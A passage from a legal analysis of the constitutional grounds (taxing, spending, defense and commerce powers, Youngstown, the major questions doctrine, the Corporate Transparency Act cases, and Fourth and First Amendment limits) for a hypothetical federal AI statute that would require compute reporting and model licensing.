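The Justice Department chose not to appeal, so no higher court will review the ruling (Richer, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*, 2026). In the *Letter to AG Blanche Regarding Defense of National Firearms Act* (2026) from Senator Padilla's office, critics objected that the department has long recognized a duty to defend any Act of Congress for which it can make a reasonable argument. Hendrix's order protected only the people and groups who sued, and their members and customers. On October 9, however, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) announced that it would stop requiring anyone to register the untaxed weapons and would run that part of the law "on a voluntary basis" (Lickenbrock, *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*, 2026). The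 ATF describes the change as enforcement discretion, so a later administration could reverse it for people the order does not cover.

The sponsors of an AI statute can avoid most of this trouble when they write it. If Part B rested on a compute tax alone, a later Congress could remove its legal basis by setting the rate to zero in a budget bill, perhaps without meaning to end the reports. The reporting duty would be much safer if the text also named the commerce power, recorded how the reports serve it, and covered only runs with a stated connection to interstate trade. Sponsors should also avoid a "temporary" starting rate of $0. The tax in *Doremus* was only a dollar, so a tiny tax would be better than none, but it would mainly support duties on the people who pay it.

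Hendrix's percentages would pose little difficulty for a compute tax, because nearly everyone reporting a large training run would owe tax on it. Owners of idle clusters would be in the same position as the gun buyers.

### Conditions on federal money

The clause that lets Congress tax also lets it spend the proceeds for the "general Welfare", and Congress may attach conditions to the money. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of federal highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. The law affected South Dakota because the state let 19-year-olds buy weak beer. The Court did not decide whether Congress could set a national drinking age directly, because Congress could attach this condition to the money even if it could not.

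The Court listed several limits on the spending power. Congress must spend for the general welfare and state its conditions clearly enough for recipients to know what they are accepting. The conditions should relate to the purpose of the money, and they may not require recipients to do something unconstitutional. The offer also can't be so large that a state has no real choice.

That last limit decided part of the 2012 health care case. The law expanded Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes, and threatened states that refused the expansion with the loss of all their Medicaid money. A typical state stood to lose more than 10 percent of its budget, compared with less than half of one percent for South Dakota in the earlier case. Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". Seven justices agreed that Congress could not take away a state's existing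 Medicaid money for refusing the expansion.

Suppose Congress gives a state university $50 million for a computing cluster on condition that it report every run of more than 10^26 operations on those machines. The grant meets all the limits because the condition is clear, closely tied to the money and easy to refuse. It would also settle the hardest commerce case, that of the university that predicts river levels, because the university would have agreed to report. Congress could also punish a grantee for filing false reports, under the reasoning of the Sabri bribery case.

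A condition on federal funds has to come from Congress or from an agency Congress has authorized to set it. Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws, as far as federal law allows. Whether federal law allows this depends on what the broadband statute lets the department require, which *Dole* does not address.

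Conditions on private recipients can run into the First Amendment. A 2003 law funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), the Court struck down the requirement, six to two. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may decide what its own program pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program.

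An AI grant could therefore require safety tests of the models it pays for. If the grant also barred a laboratory from ever publishing a model without the office's approval, it would restrict models the laboratory trained with its own money. If publishing a model's weights counts as speech, that condition would probably fail for the same reason as the prostitution policy.

Federal contracts give Congress similar influence. It could tell agencies to buy AI services only from developers that file compute reports and submit their models for testing. Many companies would agree, but any could decline. A developer with $40 billion in annual sales, including $500 million from federal agencies, could avoid the conditions by giving up 1.25 percent of its revenue, and a developer that has never sold to the government would give up nothing. Spending could therefore produce something like Part B for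 companies that want federal money, but not Part C, which has to stop even developers that want nothing from the government.

### Defense in war and peace

The words "common Defence" also appear in the taxing and spending clause, so they describe what Congress may spend money on. They do not give it a general power to regulate for security. Its defense powers come from other clauses, which let it declare war, raise and support armies, maintain a navy and make rules for the armed forces. Together with the Necessary and Proper Clause, these powers support a lot of control over private business, at least in wartime.

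During the Second World War, Congress let officials take back "excessive profits" from military contractors and subcontractors, including some subcontractors that had never dealt with the government directly. The Supreme Court upheld the law in Lichter v. United States (1948), reasoning that a Congress that could draft soldiers could also control the cost of equipping them as a necessary and proper way to support the war. It also accepted "excessive profits" as enough guidance for the officials applying the law. On the Court's reasoning, Congress could require AI developers that supply the military in a war to let the government inspect their accounts, and perhaps to give the military first use of their machines.

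Wartime controls can continue after the fighting stops. President Truman declared hostilities over on December 31, 1946, and Congress passed a new rent control law the following year. A Cleveland landlord raised rents by 40 and 60 percent the day after it took effect, and argued that the war power had ended with the war. In *Woods*, the Court ruled against the landlord because the housing shortage was a result of the war, since little housing had been built during the fighting and millions of veterans had then come home.

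Justice William O. Douglas, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that the effects of a war can last for generations, and that a Congress that could treat all of them under the war power would need no other power. He answered only that the Court was not deciding such a case. In Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair (1924), which concerned an earlier rent law for the District of Columbia, the Court had already said that a law justified by an emergency may stop being valid when the emergency ends.

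Under the defense powers, AI regulation today would have to rest on preparing for war, not on fighting or recovering from one. Congress has some power to prepare. In Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority (1936), the Court let the government keep an Alabama dam it had begun during the First World War to power munitions plants, and sell the spare electricity in peacetime. Rostker v. Goldberg (1981) is more useful for compute reporting. Congress had funded a new register of young men who could be drafted, though it had not revived the draft. The challenge was to the exclusion of women, and the Court upheld the register, stressing its deference to Congress on military matters. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War and has renewed many times, also applies in peacetime.

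A register of large clusters could have a similar purpose. In a war the armed forces might need computing power quickly, and it would help to know who had it and where the machines were, especially the idle ones. Defense therefore supports Part B's cluster trigger well, while the taxing power supports it badly. Defense is a weaker ground for requiring reports on training runs, unless Congress can show why the military needs to know about them, for example because models above a certain size are likely to be useful for attacking its networks. Congress would have to show the link to the armed forces in the hearings and in the statute's text, since the register in *Rostker* listed possible soldiers and this one would list private companies' property.

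Part C would need a narrower design. If the office could refuse a license only when tests showed that a model could break into military systems, it would be protecting something the federal government already runs, as the old law against mail robbery did. Refusing a license because a model gave bad medical advice would have no such connection. Supporters might argue that a healthy population makes a stronger army, but the Court rejected that kind of long causal chain in Lopez, and accepting it would put almost everything under the defense powers. The Atomic Energy Act, which forbids running a reactor without a federal license, relies on both defense and commerce.

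Lichter, Woods and Rostker all concerned Acts of Congress. In Youngstown, Truman seized the steel mills because troops in Korea needed steel, but he had no statute authorizing the seizure.

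## Why an agency cannot imply powers for itself

Truman's lawyers defended the steel seizure much as Hamilton had defended the bank, by adding several powers together. They argued that the president's executive power, his duty to see that officials carry out the laws, and his command of the armed forces together let him keep the mills running. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, six to three.

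An official cannot license AI models just because licensing would be useful. McCulloch does not help an official who has no statute, because the Necessary and Proper Clause leaves the choice of means to Congress, and in that case Congress had chartered the bank. If Congress has passed a statute, the dispute is over what its words allow.

### The steel seizure

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills, where workers planned to strike the next day. The companies sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Black's opinion quoted the Necessary and Proper Clause as one of the powers the Constitution gives to Congress. He wrote that the president's part in lawmaking is to recommend laws he thinks wise and veto those he thinks bad.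 Truman's order instead set a policy and told officials to carry it out, as a statute would.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, quoted McCulloch in the president's favor. Marshall had written that the Constitution would have to be adapted to "the various crises of human affairs", and Vinson thought a wartime steel shortage was one of them. But Marshall was explaining why Congress needs a wide choice of means, and he named Congress in the sentence before, so the passage is poor support for a president who acts without Congress.

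Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, agreed with Black but thought that the president's power depends on what Congress has done. He described three situations, which courts still use, as Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* notes:

- Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and his authority is at its greatest.
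- Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president can rely only on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority.
- The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's authority is then at its weakest.

Jackson thought Truman had acted against the will of Congress. Two statutes allowed the government to take property, but only on conditions that Truman had not met, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants to settle strikes.

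An order requiring a license for every covered AI model would probably fall in the zone of twilight. Congress has not authorized licensing, but it has not rejected the MONITOR Act, which is still pending. The president would therefore need some power of his own. As commander in chief he can decide which models the armed forces use, but the Constitution gives Congress the power over sales to customers in Ohio.

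The June 2026 order avoids this problem. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, in a clause quoted in Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order invokes no particular statute and predicts that courts would immediately block a mandatory version without one. *Youngstown* strongly supports that prediction.

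### Courts stop deferring to agencies

For forty years after Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges would have read it differently.

The Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes on June 28, 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. A federal rule required herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute allowed the government to put observers on boats but did not specify who would pay in that fishery. Lower courts had deferred to the government. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, and that Congress does not give an agency the power to settle a question just by writing unclearly.

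Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" terms, and judges check whether the agency stays within the limits of that discretion. Agencies still win some of these cases. In 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island read the fishing statute without deferring to the agency and upheld the same rule.

If the AI office had only Parts A and B and tried to require licenses, it would now have to persuade a judge that the Act, properly read, grants the power to license. Before 2024, it could have argued that the Act was ambiguous about licensing and that its own reading was reasonable.

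### The major questions cases

The major questions doctrine makes an agency's task harder still when it claims a very large power. Even a plausible reading of the statute may not be enough, because the agency must show clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) recounts the recent cases, all of which the government lost:

| Case | Words in the statute | Power the government claimed |
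|---|---|---|
| Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS (2021) | regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | stopping landlords from evicting tenants during the pandemic |
| NFIB v. OSHA (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people |
| West Virginia v. EPA (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | moving the country's electricity generation away from coal |
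| Biden v. Nebraska (2023) | "waive or modify" student aid rules | canceling $430 billion in student loans |
| Learning Resources v. Trump (2026) | "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property | tariffs on any product, from any country, at any rate |

The eviction case shows that courts can read "necessary" more narrowly in a statute than in the Constitution, where Marshall took it to include means that are merely useful. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) argued that people who lose their homes move in with others and spread the virus, a connection about as clear as the one between lighthouses and trade. The Court still blocked the CDC's nationwide ban on evictions, because the statute went on to list measures such as fumigation and pest control, and the ban was nothing like them.

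West Virginia v. EPA was the first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had traditionally set pollution limits based on what a power plant could achieve by running more cleanly. In 2015 it set limits that plants could meet only by generating less power from coal and more from gas, wind or sun. The agency expected coal's share of electricity to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030. Roberts wrote that the agency had found this power in a little-used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programs.

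The Supreme Court's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a law that lets the Secretary of Education change student aid rules during a national emergency. Roberts first held that the word "modify" in the law covers only modest changes. He then applied the major questions doctrine in a separate part of the opinion. There, according to Baumann's *Let's talk about that Barrett concurrence (on the “contextual major questions doctrine”)*, he rejected the argument that an emergency statute deserves a broad reading.

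The tariff case arose under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and used the Act to tax imports from nearly every country. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Small businesses and 12 states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled against the president, six to three, after the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

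Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, noted that Congress normally delegates tariff power in explicit words, often with a cap or a time limit. No president had found that power in the 1977 Act in almost half a century. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough. She counted nine verbs in the Act and eleven kinds of transaction they apply to, which makes 99 possible actions. None of the 98 besides regulating imports raises revenue. All six agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them.

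The Regulatory Review concluded that the doctrine now looks more tenuous, which is fair for foreign trade. But the three dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, also accept the doctrine and thought the 1977 Act satisfied it. Six justices therefore still support some version of it, and an agency regulating AI companies at home should expect to face it.

### Great powers and major questions

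Marshall wrote that a "great substantive and independent power" must appear in the Constitution and cannot be left to implication. The major questions doctrine applies a similar idea to statutes. Both Marshall's rule and the doctrine treat silence about an important power as evidence that nobody granted it.

Gorsuch's concurrence in the tariff case comes close to drawing this link. He traced the doctrine to old rules about corporations and agents. In a 1786 English case, a company of knife makers had broad authority from Parliament to regulate its members, and its officials seized badly made forks. The court held the seizure unlawful because Parliament had not expressly granted that "extraordinary power". Gorsuch argued that Congress is likewise a principal and executive officials are its agents, citing *A Great Power of Attorney*, a book by Gary Lawson and Guy Seidman. The book applies the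 same idea to the Constitution, treating it as a document through which the people appoint agents, including Congress. It explains the Necessary and Proper Clause by the old rule that an agent's main powers carry lesser ones with them.

Gorsuch did not base his argument on McCulloch, and Roberts cited the case only for Marshall's remark that the power to tax is a power to destroy.

Barrett's account does not depend on a constitutional rule against implying great powers. In her *Nebraska* concurrence, she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days. Most people would think the babysitter had gone too far, even though the trip was fun. They would think differently if the parent had left park tickets on the counter. Barrett concluded that readers expect Congress to make the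 biggest decisions itself unless clear words or context show otherwise.

In the tariff case, Barrett rejected Gorsuch's stricter version of the major questions doctrine, which may require judges to pass over a statute's most natural meaning. If the Constitution allows Congress to delegate a power, she asked, "who are we to get in the way?" Gorsuch replied that her babysitter example works only because people already expect an agent to have limited authority. *The Three Major Questions Doctrines*, by Piatt and Morgan, counts Roberts's version of the doctrine as a third.

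The comparison with McCulloch is useful but limited. As Reinstein reads the opinion, Marshall cared about whether a power was independent, and he upheld the bank despite its size because it was only a means. Under the major questions doctrine, courts consider the size of the power an agency claims. The EPA lost even though moving electricity generation away from coal was also only a means of cutting emissions.

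If Congress had told the Treasury in 1791 to "manage the collection and payment of public money", and Hamilton had opened his $10 million bank under those words, the bank would have been just as useful as the one Congress chartered. But a modern court would probably rule against him, because he would have used general language to create an institution larger than all the existing banks combined. He could then ask Congress for a charter. Congress has no such easy remedy when the Court finds that the Constitution does not grant it a power.

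### What an agency may still infer

Agencies still have some implied authority, because no statute can describe every step needed to carry it out. In Biden v. Missouri (2022), the Court upheld a rule requiring hospitals and other facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. The statute did not mention vaccines, but it let the Secretary of Health and Human Services set conditions to protect patients' health and safety, and the Secretary already required these facilities to control infections. The Court ruled five to four that a vaccine rule was the same kind of condition. On the same day, it blocked the mandate that covered 84 million people in workplaces generally.

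In 1897 the Court ruled that the Interstate Commerce Commission could not set maximum railroad rates for the future. Congress had let the Commission investigate railroads and order them to stop charging unreasonable rates. The Commission had also begun setting future rates, on the theory that its power to forbid unreasonable rates meant little unless it could set reasonable ones, which is very close to the reasoning of McCulloch. The Court replied that setting future rates is a different and much larger power, which Congress would have granted in clear and direct words. Congress granted the Commission that power in 1906.

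With only Parts A and B, the AI office could design the reporting form and tell companies how to count operations. It could probably also ask for the number of chips and the hours they ran, which it needs to check a total, and send back reports whose figures do not add up. But if it ordered companies to pause training until it had reviewed their reports, it would be turning a duty to report into a duty to get permission, much as the railroad commission turned a power to reject rates into a power to set them.

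### The case for reading statutes more generously

Critics of the major questions doctrine object that it has no basis in the text of the Constitution or of the statutes judges apply. In her West Virginia v. EPA dissent, Justice Kagan wrote that the doctrine had appeared as if by magic. She argued that Congress gives agencies broad powers on purpose because its members often lack the knowledge to regulate well and cannot foresee new problems. *The Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports that the great majority of commentary on the doctrine has been critical.

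The critics have good examples. A federal statute defines a drug to include any article, other than food, intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. Nicotine easily fits that definition, but in 2000 the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco. Gorsuch conceded that common sense alone would have favored the agency, but he argued that people who claim unusual delegated powers have long had to show a clear grant, as the knife makers did.

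Even if the critics won and agencies got a fairer reading of their statutes, they would still lack Congress's freedom to choose means. In the tariff case, Kagan applied no special rule and still read "regulate" to exclude a tool that would have been useful for regulating imports.

A president has a better argument in foreign affairs. Kavanaugh wrote that Congress deliberately uses broad language there, and that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. In Hamdi v. Rumsfeld (2004), a law authorizing force after the September 11 attacks allowed the military to detain an American who had fought with the Taliban, although the law did not mention detention. In Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of a deal to free hostages. It admitted that no statute specifically authorized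 this but relied on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements.

Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only where the president has constitutional powers of his own, such as his power as commander over captured enemies. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply it in foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who never apply it. He called the question open.

A president could use this argument to defend controls on who abroad may use American models. It gives much weaker support for requiring a California company to get a license before selling to customers in Ohio. Even in foreign affairs, all nine justices in the tariff case looked for authority in a statute, and the government conceded that the president cannot impose peacetime tariffs on his own.

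### An order imposing Part B or Part C

An order that copied Part B might not raise a major question. The doctrine depends on the size of the power the government claims, not the size of the industry it regulates. A quarterly report from the few companies that train the largest models costs little and prohibits nothing. A court might therefore apply only the ordinary rule and ask whether the statute the president cites, properly read, lets the government demand regular reports from private companies. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for compute reports relied on the Defense Production Act for that authority.

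An order that copied Part C would almost certainly raise a major question, because it would let an official keep a whole industry's most important new products off the market. If the president cited the same Act's power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense, most of the four factors that Kavanaugh's dissent says courts consider would hurt the government. The provision dates from 1950, when officials were worried about scarce metals such as steel and copper, and a reader at the time would not have expected it to cover the release of software. Presidents have used it mainly to direct supplies and put urgent orders first, not to decide which new products the public may have. The wording also fits badly, since refusing a license keeps a model from everyone and allocates nothing. The government would do better on expertise, because the Commerce Department already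 licenses exports and tests AI models, but that would probably not be enough.

Congress doesn't need to use any particular words to meet the test. Gorsuch wrote that "tariff", "duty" or "tax on imported goods" would each have sufficed in the 1977 Act. For AI, a sentence letting the Secretary of Commerce require a license before anyone releases a covered model would be clear enough.

The sentence should also state whether the Secretary may refuse a license. In the 1850s, the charter of Cahaba, Alabama, expressly allowed the town to license liquor sellers. The town set the fee at $1,000, fined James Burnett for selling without a license, and jailed him when he did not pay. The Alabama court ruled for Burnett because the fee was so high that it amounted to a ban, and the power to license liquor did not include the power to prohibit it.

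## Compute reporting: what Congress could require and what existing law allows

Federal law imposes reporting duties far more often than it requires licenses, and courts have seldom stopped Congress from imposing them. In 1887 Congress let the Interstate Commerce Commission demand annual reports from railroads. Banks now report large cash transactions, and lobbyists report their work for clients. Part B of the example statute would require reports on large AI training runs and computing clusters. The most useful recent test of such a duty came from a law about shell companies.

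### The Corporate Transparency Act

Most states let people form a company without naming its owners, which helps criminals move money through companies that nobody can trace to them. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021 over President Trump's veto. It covers corporations, limited liability companies and similar businesses created by filing a document with a state, and foreign companies registered to do business in one.

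Each company must tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who really owns or runs it. The report gives the name, birth date, address and identity document number of anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The company must update the report within 30 days of any change. Banks, nonprofits and many others are exempt, as are companies with more than 20 employees and more than $5 million in annual sales, so the duty falls mainly on small businesses.

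National Small Business United, a business association, sued together with Isaac Winkles, a property manager, and in 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled for them. The judge thought the Act regulated only the filing of papers to form a company, and that this filing was not commerce and was too remote from the crimes Congress wanted to stop. The Act also had no jurisdictional element limiting it to companies with a link to interstate trade.

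The judge also rejected the government's arguments based on the taxing power, national security and the Necessary and Proper Clause. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026), the judge found that the Act played no meaningful role in the government's wider regulation of commerce.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling on December 16, 2025, in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Andrew Brasher reasoned that the Act regulates existing companies rather than the formation of new ones, and that it in effect forbids anonymous business by making companies name their owners. Running a company is an economic activity, so Congress needed only a rational basis for believing that anonymous companies, taken together, substantially affect interstate commerce. Congress had found that people form more than two million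 companies a year, and law enforcement witnesses had told it how criminals used the anonymous ones. Brasher thought this was enough, and added that an economic regulation does not need a jurisdictional element.

Brasher also cited McCulloch, though not very convincingly. He quoted Marshall's remark that nobody creates a corporation "for its own sake" to help show that companies are commercial by nature. But Marshall's examples included charities and cities, which people incorporate for reasons unrelated to profit. The Act's exemptions better support Brasher's conclusion, since they leave out nonprofits and many dormant companies. The plaintiffs also failed to identify any covered company that did no business.

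The challengers suggested hypothetical companies that operate entirely within one state. Brasher replied that such cases could not sustain a facial challenge, which claims that a law is unconstitutional in all its uses. A real company of that kind could still challenge the Act as applied to it.

The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The court did not decide whether the taxing power or the Necessary and Proper Clause would also have supported the Act (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*). The plaintiffs had abandoned their First Amendment claim on appeal, so the ruling does not settle whether the reporting requirement compels speech.

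### Other courts, and what Treasury stopped collecting

The Fifth Circuit has come closest to disagreeing. In December 2024 a trial judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide in a case brought by a firearms retailer, Texas Top Cop Shop. On December 23 a Fifth Circuit panel lifted the block, finding that the government had made a "strong showing" that it could defend the law (Law360, *Texas Top Cop Shop v. Garland*, 2024). Three days later three other judges restored the block (Casady, *Whiplash*, 2024). The Supreme Court suspended it again in January 2025.

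The Fifth Circuit then held the case until Treasury finished revising its rules. A Fourth Circuit case was also undecided last summer, according to Leddy's *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up* (2026). On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear either the Alabama case or the Texas one, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). That refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so the justices have not said whether they agree with Brasher.

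The government won in Alabama but has since given up most of the reports it was allowed to collect. In March 2025 Treasury exempted every domestic company. A final rule that took effect on August 14, 2026 made the exemption permanent, and FinCEN announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported. Only foreign companies registered in the United States still have to file, and only about their foreign owners. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the change cut the number of covered businesses from tens of millions to a few thousand.

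Treasury could do this because the Act lets the Secretary exempt any class of company if its reports "would not serve the public interest" and would not be highly useful against financial crime, as long as the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree. Congress can require reports, but an agency need not collect them if the statute lets it excuse everyone. Part B has no exemption clause, and if its sponsors add one, they should limit it to something specific, such as training runs for weather forecasting.

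The final rule also changed the government's legal argument. In the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice defended the remaining duties under Congress's power over foreign commerce and the Necessary and Proper Clause, and argued that this defense was enough to defeat a facial challenge. It also noted that the Court reviews a lower court's judgment, not every statement in its opinion. The administration has therefore not committed itself to Brasher's broad account of the commerce power.

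Half the states joined a brief urging the Court to take the Alabama case, arguing that state law creates corporations and that only states should regulate their internal affairs. Shapiro and Burrus (2026) made a similar point in *Amicus Brief* and called the Act unprecedented. This objection has some force against a law that applies to companies simply because a state created them, but little against Part B, because running 100,000 chips doesn't require a state charter.

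### Electric Bond and Share

An older case is just as helpful to Part B. By the 1930s, holding companies controlled much of the country's gas and electricity business. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 made them register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and disclose their finances, contracts and officers. A company that refused could not use the mails or interstate commerce for most of its business. Electric Bond and Share, one of the largest, refused and argued that the whole Act was invalid.

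In Electric Bond & Share Co. v. SEC (1938), the Supreme Court upheld the registration rules six to one. It declined to rule on the rest of the Act, which let the Commission break up holding companies, because the registration rules could operate without it. A court that struck down the license in Part C could leave Part B in force for the same reason, especially if Congress stated in the statute that each part should remain in force if another is struck down.

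The 1935 Act is also a precedent for attaching Part B's reporting duty to the sale of a model. A bar on unreported sales would differ from a license because the developer could lift the bar by filing the report, and no official would decide whether the model should be sold.

### Reports as searches

The Alabama plaintiffs also argued that the Act violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches by letting the government search people without suspicion. Brasher cited California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974) in response. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, Treasury made banks report cash transactions above $10,000, with the customer's name, address, occupation and Social Security number. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, six to three. It found the demand reasonable because the information was limited and Congress had good grounds to believe that criminals misused such transactions.

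Brasher found the ownership reports no more detailed than the bank reports. The ownership reporting requirement also applied uniformly, so no official could single out a company to harass, and Congress had limited who could see the reports.

Part B compares well with both laws. Every developer above the threshold files the same report, which describes machines and not anyone's private affairs. A customer list would be harder to defend. In *Shultz*, Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. The majority needed their votes. If Part B made cloud companies report what each customer was training and why, a judge might share Powell's concern.

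Checking the reports raises a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment. Los Angeles once let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, and owners who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance, five to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand first. An AI office could avoid this problem by seeking a developer's training logs through a subpoena that the developer could ask a judge to narrow. The Court allows surprise inspections of some closely regulated businesses, but in *Patel* it identified only four: liquor sellers, gun dealers, mines and automobile junkyards.

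The reports might also contain trade secrets, such as how a developer divides its computing between the main training run and later fine-tuning. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co. (1984), a case about data that pesticide makers had to file, the Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep trade secrets confidential and then discloses them. Part B should therefore state who may see the reports and for what purpose.

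### Training that nobody outside will use

The trading firm that trains a model only for its own staff would have trouble avoiding Part B after the Eleventh Circuit's ruling. Brasher compared running a company with eating home-grown wheat, which Congress could regulate in *Wickard* although the wheat never left the farm. A firm that trains a model to write its trading software is spending a great deal to make money.

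Brasher described the ownership law as a ban on anonymous business. Part B could similarly be described as, in effect, a ban on training very large models in secret. Congress would need evidence that such secrecy affects interstate commerce. It might show, for instance, that a thief who stole an unreported model could use it to attack banks in other states before anyone knew to prepare.

The state university that trains a model to predict river levels is in a better position. Brasher relied on the exemption for nonprofits and on the fact that the plaintiffs hadn't found a covered company that did no business. Part B has no exemptions, and the university could present itself as a covered entity that does no business. It would lose a facial challenge, because Part B has many valid applications, but it might win a ruling that Part B is unconstitutional as applied to its project.

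The government would then have to name a larger regulation that the university's report helps to carry out. Part C would provide one. If Congress has enacted only Parts A and B, the university could use the Alabama judge's reasoning to argue that its report serves no wider scheme. The sponsors could answer this argument in advance by writing a use for the reports into the statute. For example, the statute could have the office warn the agencies that defend federal networks about what new models may be able to do.

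If Congress exempted all universities, companies might also train their models at universities to avoid reporting. An exemption only for noncommercial models that can do just one kind of task would give up less information and still remove the hardest case.

### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Although tax returns literally compel speech, courts do not treat them as a threat to free expression. But the Supreme Court has been stricter about some other reporting requirements, even when the reports are confidential.

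In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down, six to three, a California rule that made charities give the state's attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the filings confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them on its website. The Court reasoned that donors might stop giving for fear of exposure, and that the state collected names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to investigate fraud. A compute report does not name a developer's supporters, so the same strict test probably does not apply. Still, an office that leaks sensitive reports and never uses them will have trouble defending the reporting requirement under any test.

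The Court is more lenient when the government makes a business disclose facts about what it sells. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose the possible costs because the disclosure was factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome. Judges still disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising.

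Two 2024 rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are closer to AI. In X Corp. v. Bonta, the court blocked the parts of a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It did so because those parts made companies take positions on contested political subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

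In NetChoice v. Bonta, the court blocked a rule requiring online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content. California pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the court found that the First Amendment still applied because the state was making businesses give opinions about speech.

AI developers have had less success so far: xAI failed to persuade a trial judge to suspend California's law on training data summaries.

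Part B covers facts a developer already has in its logs, such as the number of operations and chips, the location of the machines and the dates of the run. Reporting them does not require the developer to take a side in a public dispute. A requirement to explain whether a model endangers society would be much closer to the report in *NetChoice*.

Test results fall in between. A developer that reports its model completed 14 of 20 tasks in a standard hacking test is giving a measurement, not an opinion, as it would be if it had to call its own model a danger to democracy. The Ninth Circuit's rulings may not extend to measurements, because courts would be reluctant to cast doubt on the long-standing requirement that drug companies report serious side effects. A sponsor who wants safety information should ask for results on specified tests and let the office judge what they mean.

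### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress has not enacted Part B, so an official who wants compute reports today would have to rely on an older statute. The best candidate is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that helps the government obtain what it needs for national defense.

Section 705 gives the president broad power to demand reports, records and sworn testimony from "any person", and to have officials inspect books and property. The president can do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" whenever it is "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. That phrase is looser than "necessary and proper", so the 1791 dispute over whether "necessary" means indispensable does not arise for these reports.

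The information must still serve the Act's purpose of ensuring that American industry can supply the national defense. Section 705 expressly covers "industry studies" of how well the country's industrial base, meaning the companies, workers and facilities that the armed forces and related programs rely on, can do this. The Act defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

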